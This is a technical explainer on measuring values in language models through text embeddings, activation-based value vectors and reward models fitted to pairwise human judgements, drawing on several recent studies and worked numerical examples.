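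The training examples determine which meaning of "honesty" the vector represents. If every supporting example shows a speaker telling the listener the truth, the vector represents only honesty towards the user. To make it also cover what the model recommends, the developer has to include examples of people giving news to a third party or withholding it. Care and autonomy need their own examples and vectors. Length is also a problem, because Kim and colleagues trained HiVES on inputs of at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and a chatbot's advice about a parent's diagnosis could easily be longer.

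Value vectors can also come from inside a language model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, and researchers can look for directions in them that correspond to particular values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the directions behind values a model expresses unprompted with those behind values a prompt requests, and extracts what the two share for each of Schwartz's ten values. Two dimensions capture 72.5 per cent of the variation among the ten shared directions, and values that Schwartz groups together form clusters in those two dimensions. This agrees with the SQuID result, although these vectors describe how a model produces text, not how an outside encoder represents it. Using them requires access to the activations, which companies seldom give for their commercial models.

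When Kim and colleagues build a value profile from a demographic group's survey answers, they use a separate procedure in which a judge model rates how strongly each answer expresses a value. The cosine similarity between the answer and the value in HiVES determines only how much that rating counts towards the profile.

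## Where text embeddings misread values, and two remedies

A general-purpose encoder tends to place "You should tell your mother about the result today" close to "You should not tell your mother about the result today", which differs by one word but gives the opposite advice. "Patients have a right to know where they stand" supports the first sentence, but the encoder will probably place it further away than the contradiction. Even an encoder that avoided this mistake could mislead a developer who embeds the definition of a value, because the definition may reveal little about how a model behaves once it follows that value.

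### Stance and wording

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) studied the problem in online deliberation, where participants write opinions in their own words and vote on other people's statements. Organisers would like to use the distance between two texts to measure disagreement, for instance to estimate how someone would vote on a statement they have not seen. In one example, a participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The encoder sentence-T5-XL rated this text as more similar to a version with both claims reversed (0.87) than to a statement that made the same argument in other words (0.82).

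Blair and colleagues explain the error by splitting the embedding space in two. The *preference subspace* $S$ contains the directions in which texts on a topic differ in stance and values. The remaining directions, which hold wording, style and the like, are *nuisance*. Let $\psi_S(x)$ be the part of a text's embedding that lies in $S$, and $\psi_\perp(x)$ the rest. A participant's own text $a$ fixes their *ideal point*, $\psi_S(a)$, and their utility for another text $x$ falls with the squared distance from that point:

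$$U(a,x)=-\lVert \psi_S(a)-\psi_S(x)\rVert^2$$

Political scientists have long used models of this kind to place legislators by their votes. Wording doesn't enter the utility at all. If the participant prefers statement $p$ to statement $n$, the difference in utility is

$$U(a,p)-U(a,n)=2\Delta_S+\lVert\psi_S(n)\rVert^2-\lVert\psi_S(p)\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta_S=\psi_S(a)\cdot(\psi_S(p)-\psi_S(n))$$

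For embeddings of length one, the difference in cosine similarity (the *cosine margin*) is instead

$$\cos(a,p)-\cos(a,n)=\Delta_S+\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_T=\psi_\perp(a)\cdot(\psi_\perp(p)-\psi_\perp(n))$$

The cosine therefore contains the preference part, $\Delta_S$, but omits the two squared lengths and adds a nuisance part, $\Delta_T$, unrelated to utility.

An invented example with one preference axis and one wording axis shows what the extra part can do.

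| Text | Preference axis | Wording axis | Cosine with the starting text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting text | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Same stance, other words | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.28 |
| Opposite stance, same words | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

The preference part of the margin is $0.6\times(0.6+0.6)=0.72$, favouring the agreeing text. The wording part is $0.8\times(-0.8-0.8)=-1.28$, so the total is −0.56 and the cosine ranks the opposing text first. The utilities are 0 for the agreeing text and −1.44 for the opposing one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for converting utility differences into probabilities, the participant would choose the agreeing text about 81 per cent of the time. The cosine always gives the wording part a weight of 1. A scorer that multiplied that part by a weight $\lambda$ would have a margin of $0.72-1.28\lambda$, and would rank the texts correctly only if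 $\lambda$ were below 0.5625.

On ordinary data the cosine often ranks texts correctly anyway, because people who share a stance tend to share vocabulary. Suppose the agreeing text also has the starting text's wording, (0.6, 0.8), and the opposing text has different wording, (−0.6, −0.8). Stance now favours the agreeing text by 0.72 and wording favours it by 1.28, so wording supplies 64 per cent of the total margin. Blair and colleagues found a pattern like this in real votes. With each of four encoders, participants approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own text roughly 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. That result can't show whether stance or wording was responsible.

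To separate the two, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts twice, once keeping the opinion but changing the vocabulary, and once keeping the vocabulary but reversing the opinion. This gave 875 *hard triplets*, each made up of an original and its two rewrites. An encoder succeeds on a triplet if it places the rewrite that agrees with the original closer to it than the one that disagrees. Sentence-T5-XL succeeded on 48.3 per cent, about the rate expected by chance. BGE-large succeeded on 6.3 per cent, and all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder Liu and colleagues use for their value definitions, on 8.2 per cent. On natural triplets, in which a participant had rated one real statement above another, the three encoders' accuracy was 65.2, 59.2 and 57.8 per cent respectively.

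Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal in the cosine comes almost entirely from nuisance that correlates with preference, but their test does not quite support "almost entirely". In the two-dimensional example, the encoder fails every hard triplet even though stance supplies 36 per cent of the margin on ordinary data. A low score means that wording outweighs stance when GPT-4o has made the two diverge as much as it can. This is still a serious weakness for value scoring, because candidate responses to one prompt usually share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so a scorer will often have to compare texts that differ mainly in what they recommend.

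### Training on constructed triplets

Blair and colleagues then trained encoders on triplets of the same kind. They started with 2,000 political and social issues, for which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions each, from strongly in favour to strongly against. GPT-4o rewrote a sample of these opinions in the two ways described above. None of the training texts came from the datasets used for testing. The loss for one triplet is

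$$\log\left(1+e^{-(\cos(a,p)-\cos(a,n))}\right),$$

which is low when the agreeing text is clearly closer. It differs from the usual contrastive loss in comparing one good match with one bad match, but this hardly matters. When the researchers substituted InfoNCE, average accuracy on natural data changed by only 0.1 points.

They also prove that a lower weight on wording gives a lower expected loss on such triplets. Suppose that, among triplets with the same preference parts, the wording part never favours the agreeing text on average and sometimes favours the opposing one. Then every $\lambda$ with $0 \le \lambda < 1$ gives a lower expected loss than $\lambda=1$, because the expected loss is convex in $\lambda$ and already rising at $\lambda=0$, so it keeps rising up to $\lambda=1$. In the two-dimensional example, the loss is 0.40 at $\lambda=0$ and 1.01 at $\lambda=1$.

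However, the loss keeps falling as $\lambda$ drops below zero. At $\lambda=-0.5$ it is 0.23, and a scorer with that weight would treat different wording as a sign of agreement. Blair and colleagues therefore stop training early. For sentence-T5-XL they use 750 triplets and 46 training steps, which take less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The theorem describes an idealised scorer with a single adjustable weight on wording, but real training changes the encoder itself, so the main evidence for the method is its results.

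| Encoder | Natural triplets, before | Natural triplets, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

The figures for natural triplets are averages over 11 datasets from deliberation projects, with 1,462 participants in all. The topics include abortion, campus protests, Brexit and a minimum wage in Seattle.

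The gains on hard triplets are large, but GPT-4o wrote the training and test triplets from the same instructions, so an encoder could improve partly by learning how GPT-4o paraphrases and reverses opinions. The best encoder gains 3.4 points on the natural triplets, which are a fairer test. Roughly half of that gain doesn't depend on separating stance from wording. When trained on 2,000 triplets in which the agreeing text also shared the original's vocabulary, the encoder reached 67.0 per cent on natural triplets but only 59.3 per cent on hard ones.

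The benefits of training also vary by participant and by encoder. Training made sentence-T5-XL more accurate for 52 per cent of the 442 participants in the test data and less accurate for 31 per cent. After training, BGE-large and all-mpnet-base-v2 still rank the wrong text first in about seven out of ten hard triplets, so a developer cannot assume that the remedy will work on any given encoder.

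GPT-4o also sorted 913 of the trained encoder's remaining errors by cause. It attributed 61 per cent to surface similarity and 20.5 per cent to participants having written too little to reveal their view. In 16.9 per cent, both statements broadly matched the participant's view but differed on a finer point of value. This last group is closest to the invented case, where Response A (tell the parent everything at once) and Response C (ask how much they want to know) both favour openness with the parent, but to different degrees.

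### Learning a projection from votes

Where participants have already voted on a topic, Blair and colleagues leave the encoder alone and learn which directions in its space matter for that topic. They fit a matrix $L$ that reduces each embedding to a short list of numbers, and score a statement by squared distance in the smaller space:

$$U(a,x)=-\lVert L^\top\psi(a)-L^\top\psi(x)\rVert^2$$

The fitting program adjusts $L$ until each participant's text tends to lie closer to the statements they preferred than to the ones they rejected. The model still uses the ideal-point utility, but the votes now determine the preference subspace.

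With 20 numbers per text and a separate matrix for each of the 11 datasets, the method correctly orders 77.6 per cent of natural triplets and 81.1 per cent of hard triplets, without training on any hard ones. The encoder hasn't changed, so its embeddings must already have contained the information about stance, but everything else in them obscured it in the cosine. Subtracting the average worked for Pellert and colleagues for a similar reason. Even with one number per text, the method scores 70.1 per cent on natural data, slightly more than the retrained encoder. With 20 numbers, it needs only about 50 labelled triplets per topic to overtake the retrained encoder, and the gains level off by about 1,000.

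Replacing the distance in the utility with a dot product leaves natural accuracy almost unchanged, at 77.9 per cent, but lowers hard accuracy to 73.3 per cent. A dot product favours extreme statements. If a participant sits at 0.5 on a single axis, a statement at 1.0 scores 0.5, while a statement at 0.5 scores only 0.25 even though it matches the participant exactly. Value scores computed as a dot product with a value vector, as in HiVES, have the same property. This suits a standard of "the more honest the better", but not one that calls for a moderate amount of a value.

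The two methods can also be combined. A projection fitted on the retrained encoder reaches 78.0 per cent on natural triplets and 87.4 per cent on hard ones. Blair and colleagues suggest that a projection fitted to votes on ordinary data includes some directions that encode wording, because wording predicts votes there, and that the retrained encoder has fewer such directions.

Blair and colleagues' main tests cover the order in which one participant ranks statements. They do not measure whether a given distance means the same amount of disagreement for two different people. Ratings from 0 to 6 in three of the surveys allow a partial check. On one abortion survey, the rank correlation between similarity and rating rose from 0.42 with the original encoder to 0.72 with the projection, but on the survey about chatbot personalisation it rose only from 0.25 to 0.33. Blair and colleagues think the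 embeddings can help people make sense of a debate and bring out a range of views, but they advise against treating the embeddings as a perfect record of anyone's considered judgement or basing binding decisions on them.

Votes also leave out people's reasons, which Edelman and colleagues see as a defect of preference records in general. A projection fitted to votes therefore can't separate a concern for honesty from a concern for the parent's rights. To score honesty, a developer would have to replace the votes with judgements about which of two texts is more honest. The same formula could then learn directions for honesty, but Blair and colleagues did not try this.

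### What a description leaves out

The advice in the sentence about the mother is at least explicit. A definition such as "giving honest, constructive feedback on creative work" leaves much more implicit, including what else will change in a model that learns to follow it. The model might also become more willing to contradict experts, or less warm towards someone in distress. Liu and colleagues measured such side effects and tested whether comparing embeddings could predict them.

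They trained models on one value at a time, using 49 of the 66 values they had drawn from Anthropic's constitution, because public preference data contained too few examples of the other 17. For each value, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is better than the other, with 4,000 pairs. They also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, with 5,000 examples per value. They applied both methods to four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which gave eight complete sets of results.

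Each trained model then faced conflict scenarios between pairs of the 66 values, and a judge model rated how well its behaviour followed each value. Let $a$ be the average rating for value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ the rating afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The effect of the training is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

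If training on honesty raises the rating for care from 0.4 to 0.7, the effect is $0.3/0.6=0.5$, or half of the possible improvement. If the rating falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the effect is −0.25. The effects form a matrix with 49 rows, one for each value trained, and 66 columns, one for each value tested.

Training a model on one value had substantial side effects on others. For Qwen-3-8B trained with DPO, the effect on the trained value averaged 0.33, while effects on the other values averaged 0.18 in magnitude. The worst side effect was −0.79, meaning that a model lost most of its adherence to a value it had not been trained to give up.

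Liu and colleagues then compared five ways of representing a value as a list of numbers:

- The embedding of the value's written description.
- An embedding of behaviour. The same encoder embeds responses that support the value and responses that oppose it, and the researchers average the differences.
- A difference in weights between two copies of the model, one trained on the supporting responses and the other on the opposing ones.
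- A *persona vector*, the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of response.
- A gradient direction, which estimates how a step of training on the value's examples would move the model's activations.

Each representation was scored by how well the cosine between two values tracked their $G$ across all pairs, measured by Spearman's rank correlation. The score is 1 if cosine and $G$ rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Description embeddings scored 0.05, and the best methods based on activations scored 0.45.

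No method of this type could reach a correlation of 1, because the cosine between honesty and care is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may raise care without training on care raising honesty. To find the highest realistic score, the researchers correlated the matrix of effects with a symmetrical version of itself and got about 0.89. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of how much variation in the ranking of effects each method accounts for: about a fifth for activations, well under 1% for descriptions, and about 79% for a perfect symmetrical method. The activation-based methods are therefore much better than descriptions, but still miss most of the variation.

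The encoder is only part of the problem. Giving the same encoder examples of behaviour instead of descriptions raised the correlation substantially, though the activation-based methods still did better. A developer who has only a text encoder should therefore embed examples of a value at work, not just its definition.

Some features of the experiment limit its conclusions. A single model, Qwen-3.6-27B, labelled the preference pairs, wrote the imitation examples and test scenarios, and judged the responses. If its interpretation of a value were wrong, the error would affect both the training and the test, and the training would still look successful. The effects also depend on the training method. The matrices correlate at around 0.9 when only the base model differs, but at about 0.65 when one comes from DPO and the other from supervised fine-tuning. A representation that ignores the training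 method can't predict that difference.

Most importantly, the experiment tested relations between values, while a value score rates a single response. An encoder could fail to predict that training a model on honesty also changes how caring it is, and still sort honest responses from dishonest ones. The correlation of 0.05 is strong evidence against using description embeddings to group values or predict which will interfere with one another, as existing taxonomies of model values do, but weaker evidence against using them to score a response.

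### Reading a value vector from activations

A value vector in activation space uses the same subtraction as a value vector in an encoder's space. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* sets out the usual recipe. A language model answers a large set of prompts, and a judge model sorts the responses into those that express the value, $R_{\text{exp}}$, and those that don't, $R_{\text{un}}$. For each response $r$, the researchers take the model's activations at one layer, $l$, and average them over all the tokens to get $\bar a^{\,l}(r)$. The value vector is the difference between the two group averages:

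$$v^{\,l}=\frac{1}{|R_{\text{exp}}|}\sum_{r\in R_{\text{exp}}}\bar a^{\,l}(r)\;-\;\frac{1}{|R_{\text{un}}|}\sum_{r\in R_{\text{un}}}\bar a^{\,l}(r)$$

Averaging over many prompts should cancel the details of any one prompt, and *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* uses 26,334 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For their persona vectors, Liu and colleagues generate the two groups of responses, up to 1,000 in each, by instructing the model to support or oppose the value. To choose a layer in the smaller models, they add each candidate vector to the model's activations and keep the one that shifts its behaviour most strongly towards the value. The choice mattered little, since the relations between values were similar at nearly every layer they examined.

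The vector can capture obedience to the instructions as well as the value. According to *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, vectors from responses to a value-setting prompt overlap only partly with vectors from unprompted responses. The part found only in the prompted vectors makes the model more obedient to instructions, even in tasks unrelated to values. Liu and colleagues' procedure should avoid most of this, because the model follows an instruction in both groups and the subtraction removes what the groups share. A developer who compared prompted responses with unprompted ones would get a vector that mixes honesty with compliance.

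Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, use a linear classifier in place of the difference in averages. Their method, ConVA, fits a formula that estimates the probability that a text with activations $e$ expresses the value:

$$P_V(e)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot e+b)}}$$

The texts with a probability of one half form a flat boundary between the two groups, and the vector $w$ is perpendicular to it. The value vector is $w/\lVert w\rVert$, which is $w$ scaled to length one. Both methods give the same direction if the activations vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, the classifier gives less weight to noisy coordinates. Suppose the group averages differ by 1 on each of two independent coordinates, and the second has nine times the variance of the first. The difference in averages points along (1, 1),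 while the best linear classifier points along (1, 1/9).

Neither calculation helps if the examples are skewed. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value "security", the texts that supported it were full of words such as "online", "digital" and "financial", which hardly appeared in the others. A classifier trained on these texts would learn to detect computer security. They therefore asked GPT-4o to write the supporting texts first, then rewrite each one so that the characters acted on the opposite value but the setting and sentence structure stayed the same. The two groups then shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, up from 3. Most of the remaining differences concerned the value itself, such as "safe" in the supporting texts and "unpredictability" in the opposing ones.

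Jin and colleagues' matched pairs resemble Blair and colleagues' opposing rewrites, but serve a different purpose. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting an opposing text with the same wording from the starting text gives $(0.6,0.8)-(-0.6,0.8)=(1.2,0)$, a vector with no wording component. Subtracting an opposing text with different wording gives $(0.6,0.8)-(-0.6,-0.8)=(1.2,1.6)$, which reflects wording more than stance. Opposing texts with the same wording are therefore the ones to use when building a value vector, even though they mislead cosine comparisons. A developer could also use such pairs to build vectors in an ordinary encoder's space, including those of HiVES.

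Three people checked 200 of ConVA's texts and judged between 95 and 99 per cent of them suitable. Jin and colleagues also translated each vector into the words it makes a model more likely to produce. The vector for achievement gave "perseverance" and "persistence", and the one for hedonism gave "indulge" and "treats". The vector for self-direction gave "independence" along with fragments of computer code. The top word for security was "installing", which suggests that the matching may not have removed the word's digital meaning.

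A stronger test is to add the vector to a model's activations and see whether its answers change. On Llama-2-7b-chat, three human raters found that ConVA made answers favour the intended value in 79 to 87 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 per cent when a prompt told the model to hold that value. So the model does use these directions when it produces text. But the intervention also damaged unrelated abilities, lowering the average score on four subjects from a general knowledge test from 0.476 to 0.272. The score recovered to 0.455 only when a separate detector switched the intervention off for questions unrelated to values. Evidently, either the direction encodes more than the value, or adding the vector disturbs other information the model uses.

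The vectors don't fully reproduce the relations between human values either. Values that Schwartz groups together had vectors with similar directions, but so did some that he places in opposition, such as security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's understanding of values conflicts with people's. A simpler explanation may be that the supporting texts for every value describe people behaving admirably. All ten vectors would then share a component for admirable behaviour, as the questionnaire statements did in Pellert and colleagues' study. Subtracting the average of the ten vectors would test this.

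The approach also assumes that one direction can represent a value. Jin and colleagues point out that some concepts, such as the hours of the day, seem to need at least two dimensions. Autonomy might too, if a model has separate representations of the user's freedom to decide and the parent's.

### Agreement between models, and sets of values

A persona vector from one model is little guide to another unless the two models arrange values similarly. Liu and colleagues computed the similarities among all 66 persona vectors in each of their eight combinations of base model and training method. Between combinations, these similarities had an average rank correlation of 0.84, so models from two families and of quite different sizes largely place the same values close together. Part of this consistency may come from the procedure, since Gemini-3.7-flash generated all the instructions for supporting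 and opposing each value. The models were probably also trained on much of the same text.

Two models can give similar distances between values but different groups. Liu and colleagues used persona vectors to sort the 266 values from *Values in the Wild* into four groups, called attunement, rigour, stewardship and integrity. The groups found with one model matched the pattern of training effects in other models better than two earlier taxonomies did. But when they repeated the sorting with a smaller model from another family, agreement between the two sets of groups was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 means identical groups, even though the distances behind them correlated at 0.82. Many values evidently lie near a border, where a small change in distance moves them from one group to another.

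A developer might also want to know whether the values in a standard will be compatible when a model learns them all. Liu and colleagues define the *coherence* of a set of values as the average cosine between pairs of values in the set. (This is unrelated to the coherence of a shared meaning in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' work.) If honesty and autonomy have a cosine of 0.6, honesty and care 0.1, and autonomy and care 0.2, the coherence of the set is 0.3. Liu's team built 64 sets of six values and trained a separate copy of Qwen-3-8B on each.

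They then tested how firmly each copy kept to its values. They inserted a reply that violated the values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and followed it with a user request to continue. In the invented case, the inserted reply might advise the user to hide the test result and invent an excuse for the doctor's calls. A robust model would return to honest advice. After adjusting for how well each copy followed its values without the inserted reply, they found a correlation of 0.43 between robustness and coherence measured by persona vectors. With description embeddings the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

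This comparison favours persona vectors. The researchers chose the 64 sets so that coherence by persona vectors would vary widely, but they didn't do the same for coherence by descriptions. A correlation is harder to detect when one quantity hardly varies, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.12 probably overstates the difference between the methods. The link also has more than one explanation. Six values that lie close together may amount to one value with six names, so the model receives 12,000 examples of much the same behaviour, whereas a set of dissimilar values would give it about 2,000 examples of each. If that is the reason, a developer could make a model more robust by removing honesty or care from the standard, which would defeat the purpose of having both.

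### What each method requires

The methods differ most in the data and access they need.

| Method | Data | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on constructed triplets | 500 to 1,000 triplets written by a language model | The encoder's weights |
| Projection learned from votes | From about 50 comparisons on the same topic | The encoder's embeddings only |
| Value vector from activations | Responses that support and oppose the value, from about 100 pairs | A language model's activations |

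Constructed triplets are the easiest data to obtain, because nobody has to vote or answer a survey. A developer can have a language model write them for honesty, care and autonomy in an afternoon, and should then have people check that each reversed text really opposes the value. Retraining requires an encoder with open weights, which rules out encoders that companies offer only as an online service. A projection is still possible with those encoders, since it needs only the embeddings the service returns.

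Collecting votes is practical when the subject is narrow. A hospital that runs a chatbot for patients' families could collect a few hundred comparisons about breaking bad news and fit a projection to them. A general-purpose assistant receives questions on any subject, and a projection learned from votes on one topic may not work for another. The 9-point gap on natural data between the topic-specific projections and the retrained encoder suggests that much of what determines people's preferences is specific to the topic.

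A company can read the activations of its own models, and anyone can read those of a model with open weights. A regulator who can see only a closed model's answers might run them through an open model and read the activations there. The agreement between models gives some reason to expect this to work. But the score would describe how the open model represents the answer, which may differ from what the closed model computed while writing it. Liu and colleagues compared values with one another across models, but did not score one model's responses with another model's vectors.

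## How a preference model is fitted to human judgements

Building a value vector requires texts already sorted by value, whereas a preference model needs only people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. People often find it far easier to choose between responses than to score them consistently. The most common kind of preference model is the *reward model*, which gives each response a single number.

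### From choices to scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model that already follows instructions generates two responses to each prompt, and a human judge marks the one they prefer. The developer then takes a copy of the language model and adds a layer that converts its final activations into one number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The network processes one response at a time, so a response's score doesn't depend on the other response.

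The judges' instructions determine what the score means. In the invented case, a judge asked which response is more honest will probably choose Response A (tell the parent everything at once) over Response B (wait, and answer gently if asked), while a judge asked which is more caring may choose B. Most reward models are trained on judgements of which response is better overall, so the data don't show how each judge weighed honesty against care.

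The *Bradley–Terry model* links scores to choices. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that judges choose partly at random, picking the higher-scoring response more often as the gap widens:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when $y$ scores 1 higher, and 95 per cent when $y$ scores 3 higher.

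The loss follows from a simple principle, which is to choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Let $y_i^+$ be the response that the judge chose in comparison $i$, and $y_i^-$ the one they rejected. If the judges choose independently, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Dividing by the number of comparisons, $n$, gives

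$$L(r)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

Each term equals $\log(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$. Blair and colleagues' loss for triplets is the same formula with cosines in place of scores.

During training, each comparison shifts the gap between the two responses' scores in favour of the chosen response, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the rejected one. Suppose the model gives A a 75 per cent chance of being chosen over B. Each judge who chooses A widens the gap in proportion to 0.25, and each judge who chooses B narrows it in proportion to 0.75. If three in four judges choose A, these changes cancel ($3\times0.25=0.75$) and the gap stays the same. In general, the gap for a single pair settles at $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where the model's predicted probability for A equals the share $p$ of judges who choose A.

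If 75 per cent of judges prefer A to B, the gap between their scores is $\ln 3\approx1.10$. If 60 per cent prefer B to Response C (ask the parent how much they want to know), that gap is $\ln 1.5\approx0.41$. The gap between A and C must be the sum, $\ln 4.5\approx1.50$, so the model predicts that 81.8 per cent will prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. If all the judges had preferred A to B, no finite gap would fit best, because a wider one would always lower the loss.

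### A score without a zero

The loss contains only differences between scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of A, B and C changes no prediction, so the scores 1.50, 0.41 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.50, 100.41 and 100. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because no judge compares responses to different prompts:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)\quad\text{gives}\quad r'(x,y)-r'(x,y')=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$$

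A reward score therefore has no natural zero. If an answer about a diagnosis scores 2 and an answer about tax scores 1, the comparisons give no reason to think the first is better. A trained network's scores do include some constant for each prompt, but the judges' choices did not determine it.

Some uses of a preference model don't need its scores to have a fixed zero. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt requires only their order. A developer comparing two policies on the same prompts can average the scores of each, because the unknown constant added to each prompt's scores cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. But a rule such as "block every response that scores below 0" does need a fixed zero, and the data don't provide one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* makes this objection to ordinary reward models and proposes a model that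 assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. Some of its training responses are also labelled good, normal or bad, which ties regions of the scale to absolute quality. Ranking a response against reference texts is another way to fix the scale.

The unit is fixed, unlike the zero. A gap of $\ln 3$ always means odds of three to one, so the problem of hours and minutes in the car example doesn't arise within one model. However, a reward gap measures how consistently judges choose, which can differ from how strongly they feel, so we can't infer a value's intensity from it. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, so that gap will be large. Judges may divide over A and B because honesty and care both matter a great deal to them, and that gap will be small.

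### When one number per response does not fit

Suppose the developer now asks judges to compare A with C, and they split 55 to 45 in favour of A. The model had predicted 81.8 per cent for A. No set of three scores can match all three splits, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

| Pair | Share of judges who prefer the first | Fit without A–C comparisons | Fit with equal numbers of each pair | Fit with four times as many A–C comparisons |
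| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 75% | 75% | 65% | 62% |
| B over C | 60% | 60% | 50% | 47% |
| A over C | 55% | 82% | 65% | 58% |

The column for equal numbers is easy to check because, at the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with B and 55 per cent of those with C, an average of 65. B wins 25 and 60 per cent, and C wins 40 and 45 per cent, so both average 42.5. The model therefore gives B and C the same score, even though 60 per cent of judges prefer B to C. When A–C comparisons are four times as common, the model ranks C above B. The judges have the same opinions throughout the table, so the order changes only because the developer showed them a different mix of pairs.

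Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general result about the loss. Apart from a constant, it is the average, over the pairs in the data, of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the judges' actual split and the predicted one. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Fitting therefore compromises by finding the Bradley–Terry model closest to the judges' choices, with more frequent pairs counting for more.

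More data does not remove the error that arises when judges' choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues simulated judges who followed the model and judges who did not, with the same set of scores coming closest to describing both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores moved steadily towards that set in both cases. The average error in the predicted splits fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for judges who followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those who did not.

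A developer can test whether one score per response is enough by multiplying odds around a loop. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats B are $h(A)/h(B)$, where $h=e^{r}$. For a loop from A to B to C and back to A, everything cancels:

$$\frac{h(A)}{h(B)}\cdot\frac{h(B)}{h(C)}\cdot\frac{h(C)}{h(A)}=1$$

In the example the product is $3\times1.5\times\frac{45}{55}\approx3.7$, so the model can't be right. The test requires many judgements of the same three responses, which preference datasets seldom contain.

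Pukdee and colleagues offer a second check, which looks at how the developer produced the pairs. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winning response comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the losing response comes independently from another, $p_-$. Given a pair $\{y,y'\}$, the odds that $y$ is the winner are

$$\frac{p_+(y\mid x)\,p_-(y'\mid x)}{p_+(y'\mid x)\,p_-(y\mid x)}$$

The Bradley–Terry model expresses the odds that one response is preferred to another as a ratio of two quantities, one for each response. The log of a response's quantity is its score, $r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of response $y$ to prompt $x$ among winners and losers. The score is high for responses that appear much more often among winners than among losers.

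Pairs made by editing, such as Jin and colleagues' matched texts, break this condition because one response depends on the other. A reward model that gives each response a single score may therefore fit such pairs badly, but not necessarily, because some dependent pairs also satisfy the loop test.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Judges can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which may happen when a different consideration decides each comparison. They might prefer A to B because A is more honest, B to C because B spares the parent a hard question, and C to A because C leaves the parent freer to choose. A single score can't represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

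The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version the vectors have two coordinates. For a response with vector $v=(v_1,v_2)$ and a rival with vector $v'=(v'_1,v'_2)$, the pair's score is

$$s(y\succ y')=v_1v'_2-v_2v'_1$$

and the probability that a judge prefers $y$ is $\sigma(s)$. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of $s$, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Mathematicians call a formula with this property *skew-symmetric*. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If every vector has the form $(r,1)$, then $s=r-r'$.

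For vectors of length one, $s$ is the sine of the angle measured anticlockwise from $v$ to $v'$. Three vectors placed 120 degrees apart therefore make a circle of preferences:

$$v_A=(1,0),\qquad v_B=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_C=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The score for A over B is $1\cdot\frac{\sqrt3}{2}-0\approx0.866$, and the scores for B over C and C over A are the same. Since $\sigma(0.866)\approx0.70$, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70 per cent of the time.

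The full model uses several planes of this kind and adds up their scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough planes, it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. A network that processes two responses together can also represent circular preferences, but it has to process 190 pairs to compare 20 responses, and its output can change with the order of the responses in a pair. The General Preference Model needs less computation because it computes one vector for each of the 20 responses and then calculates the preference scores from those vectors.

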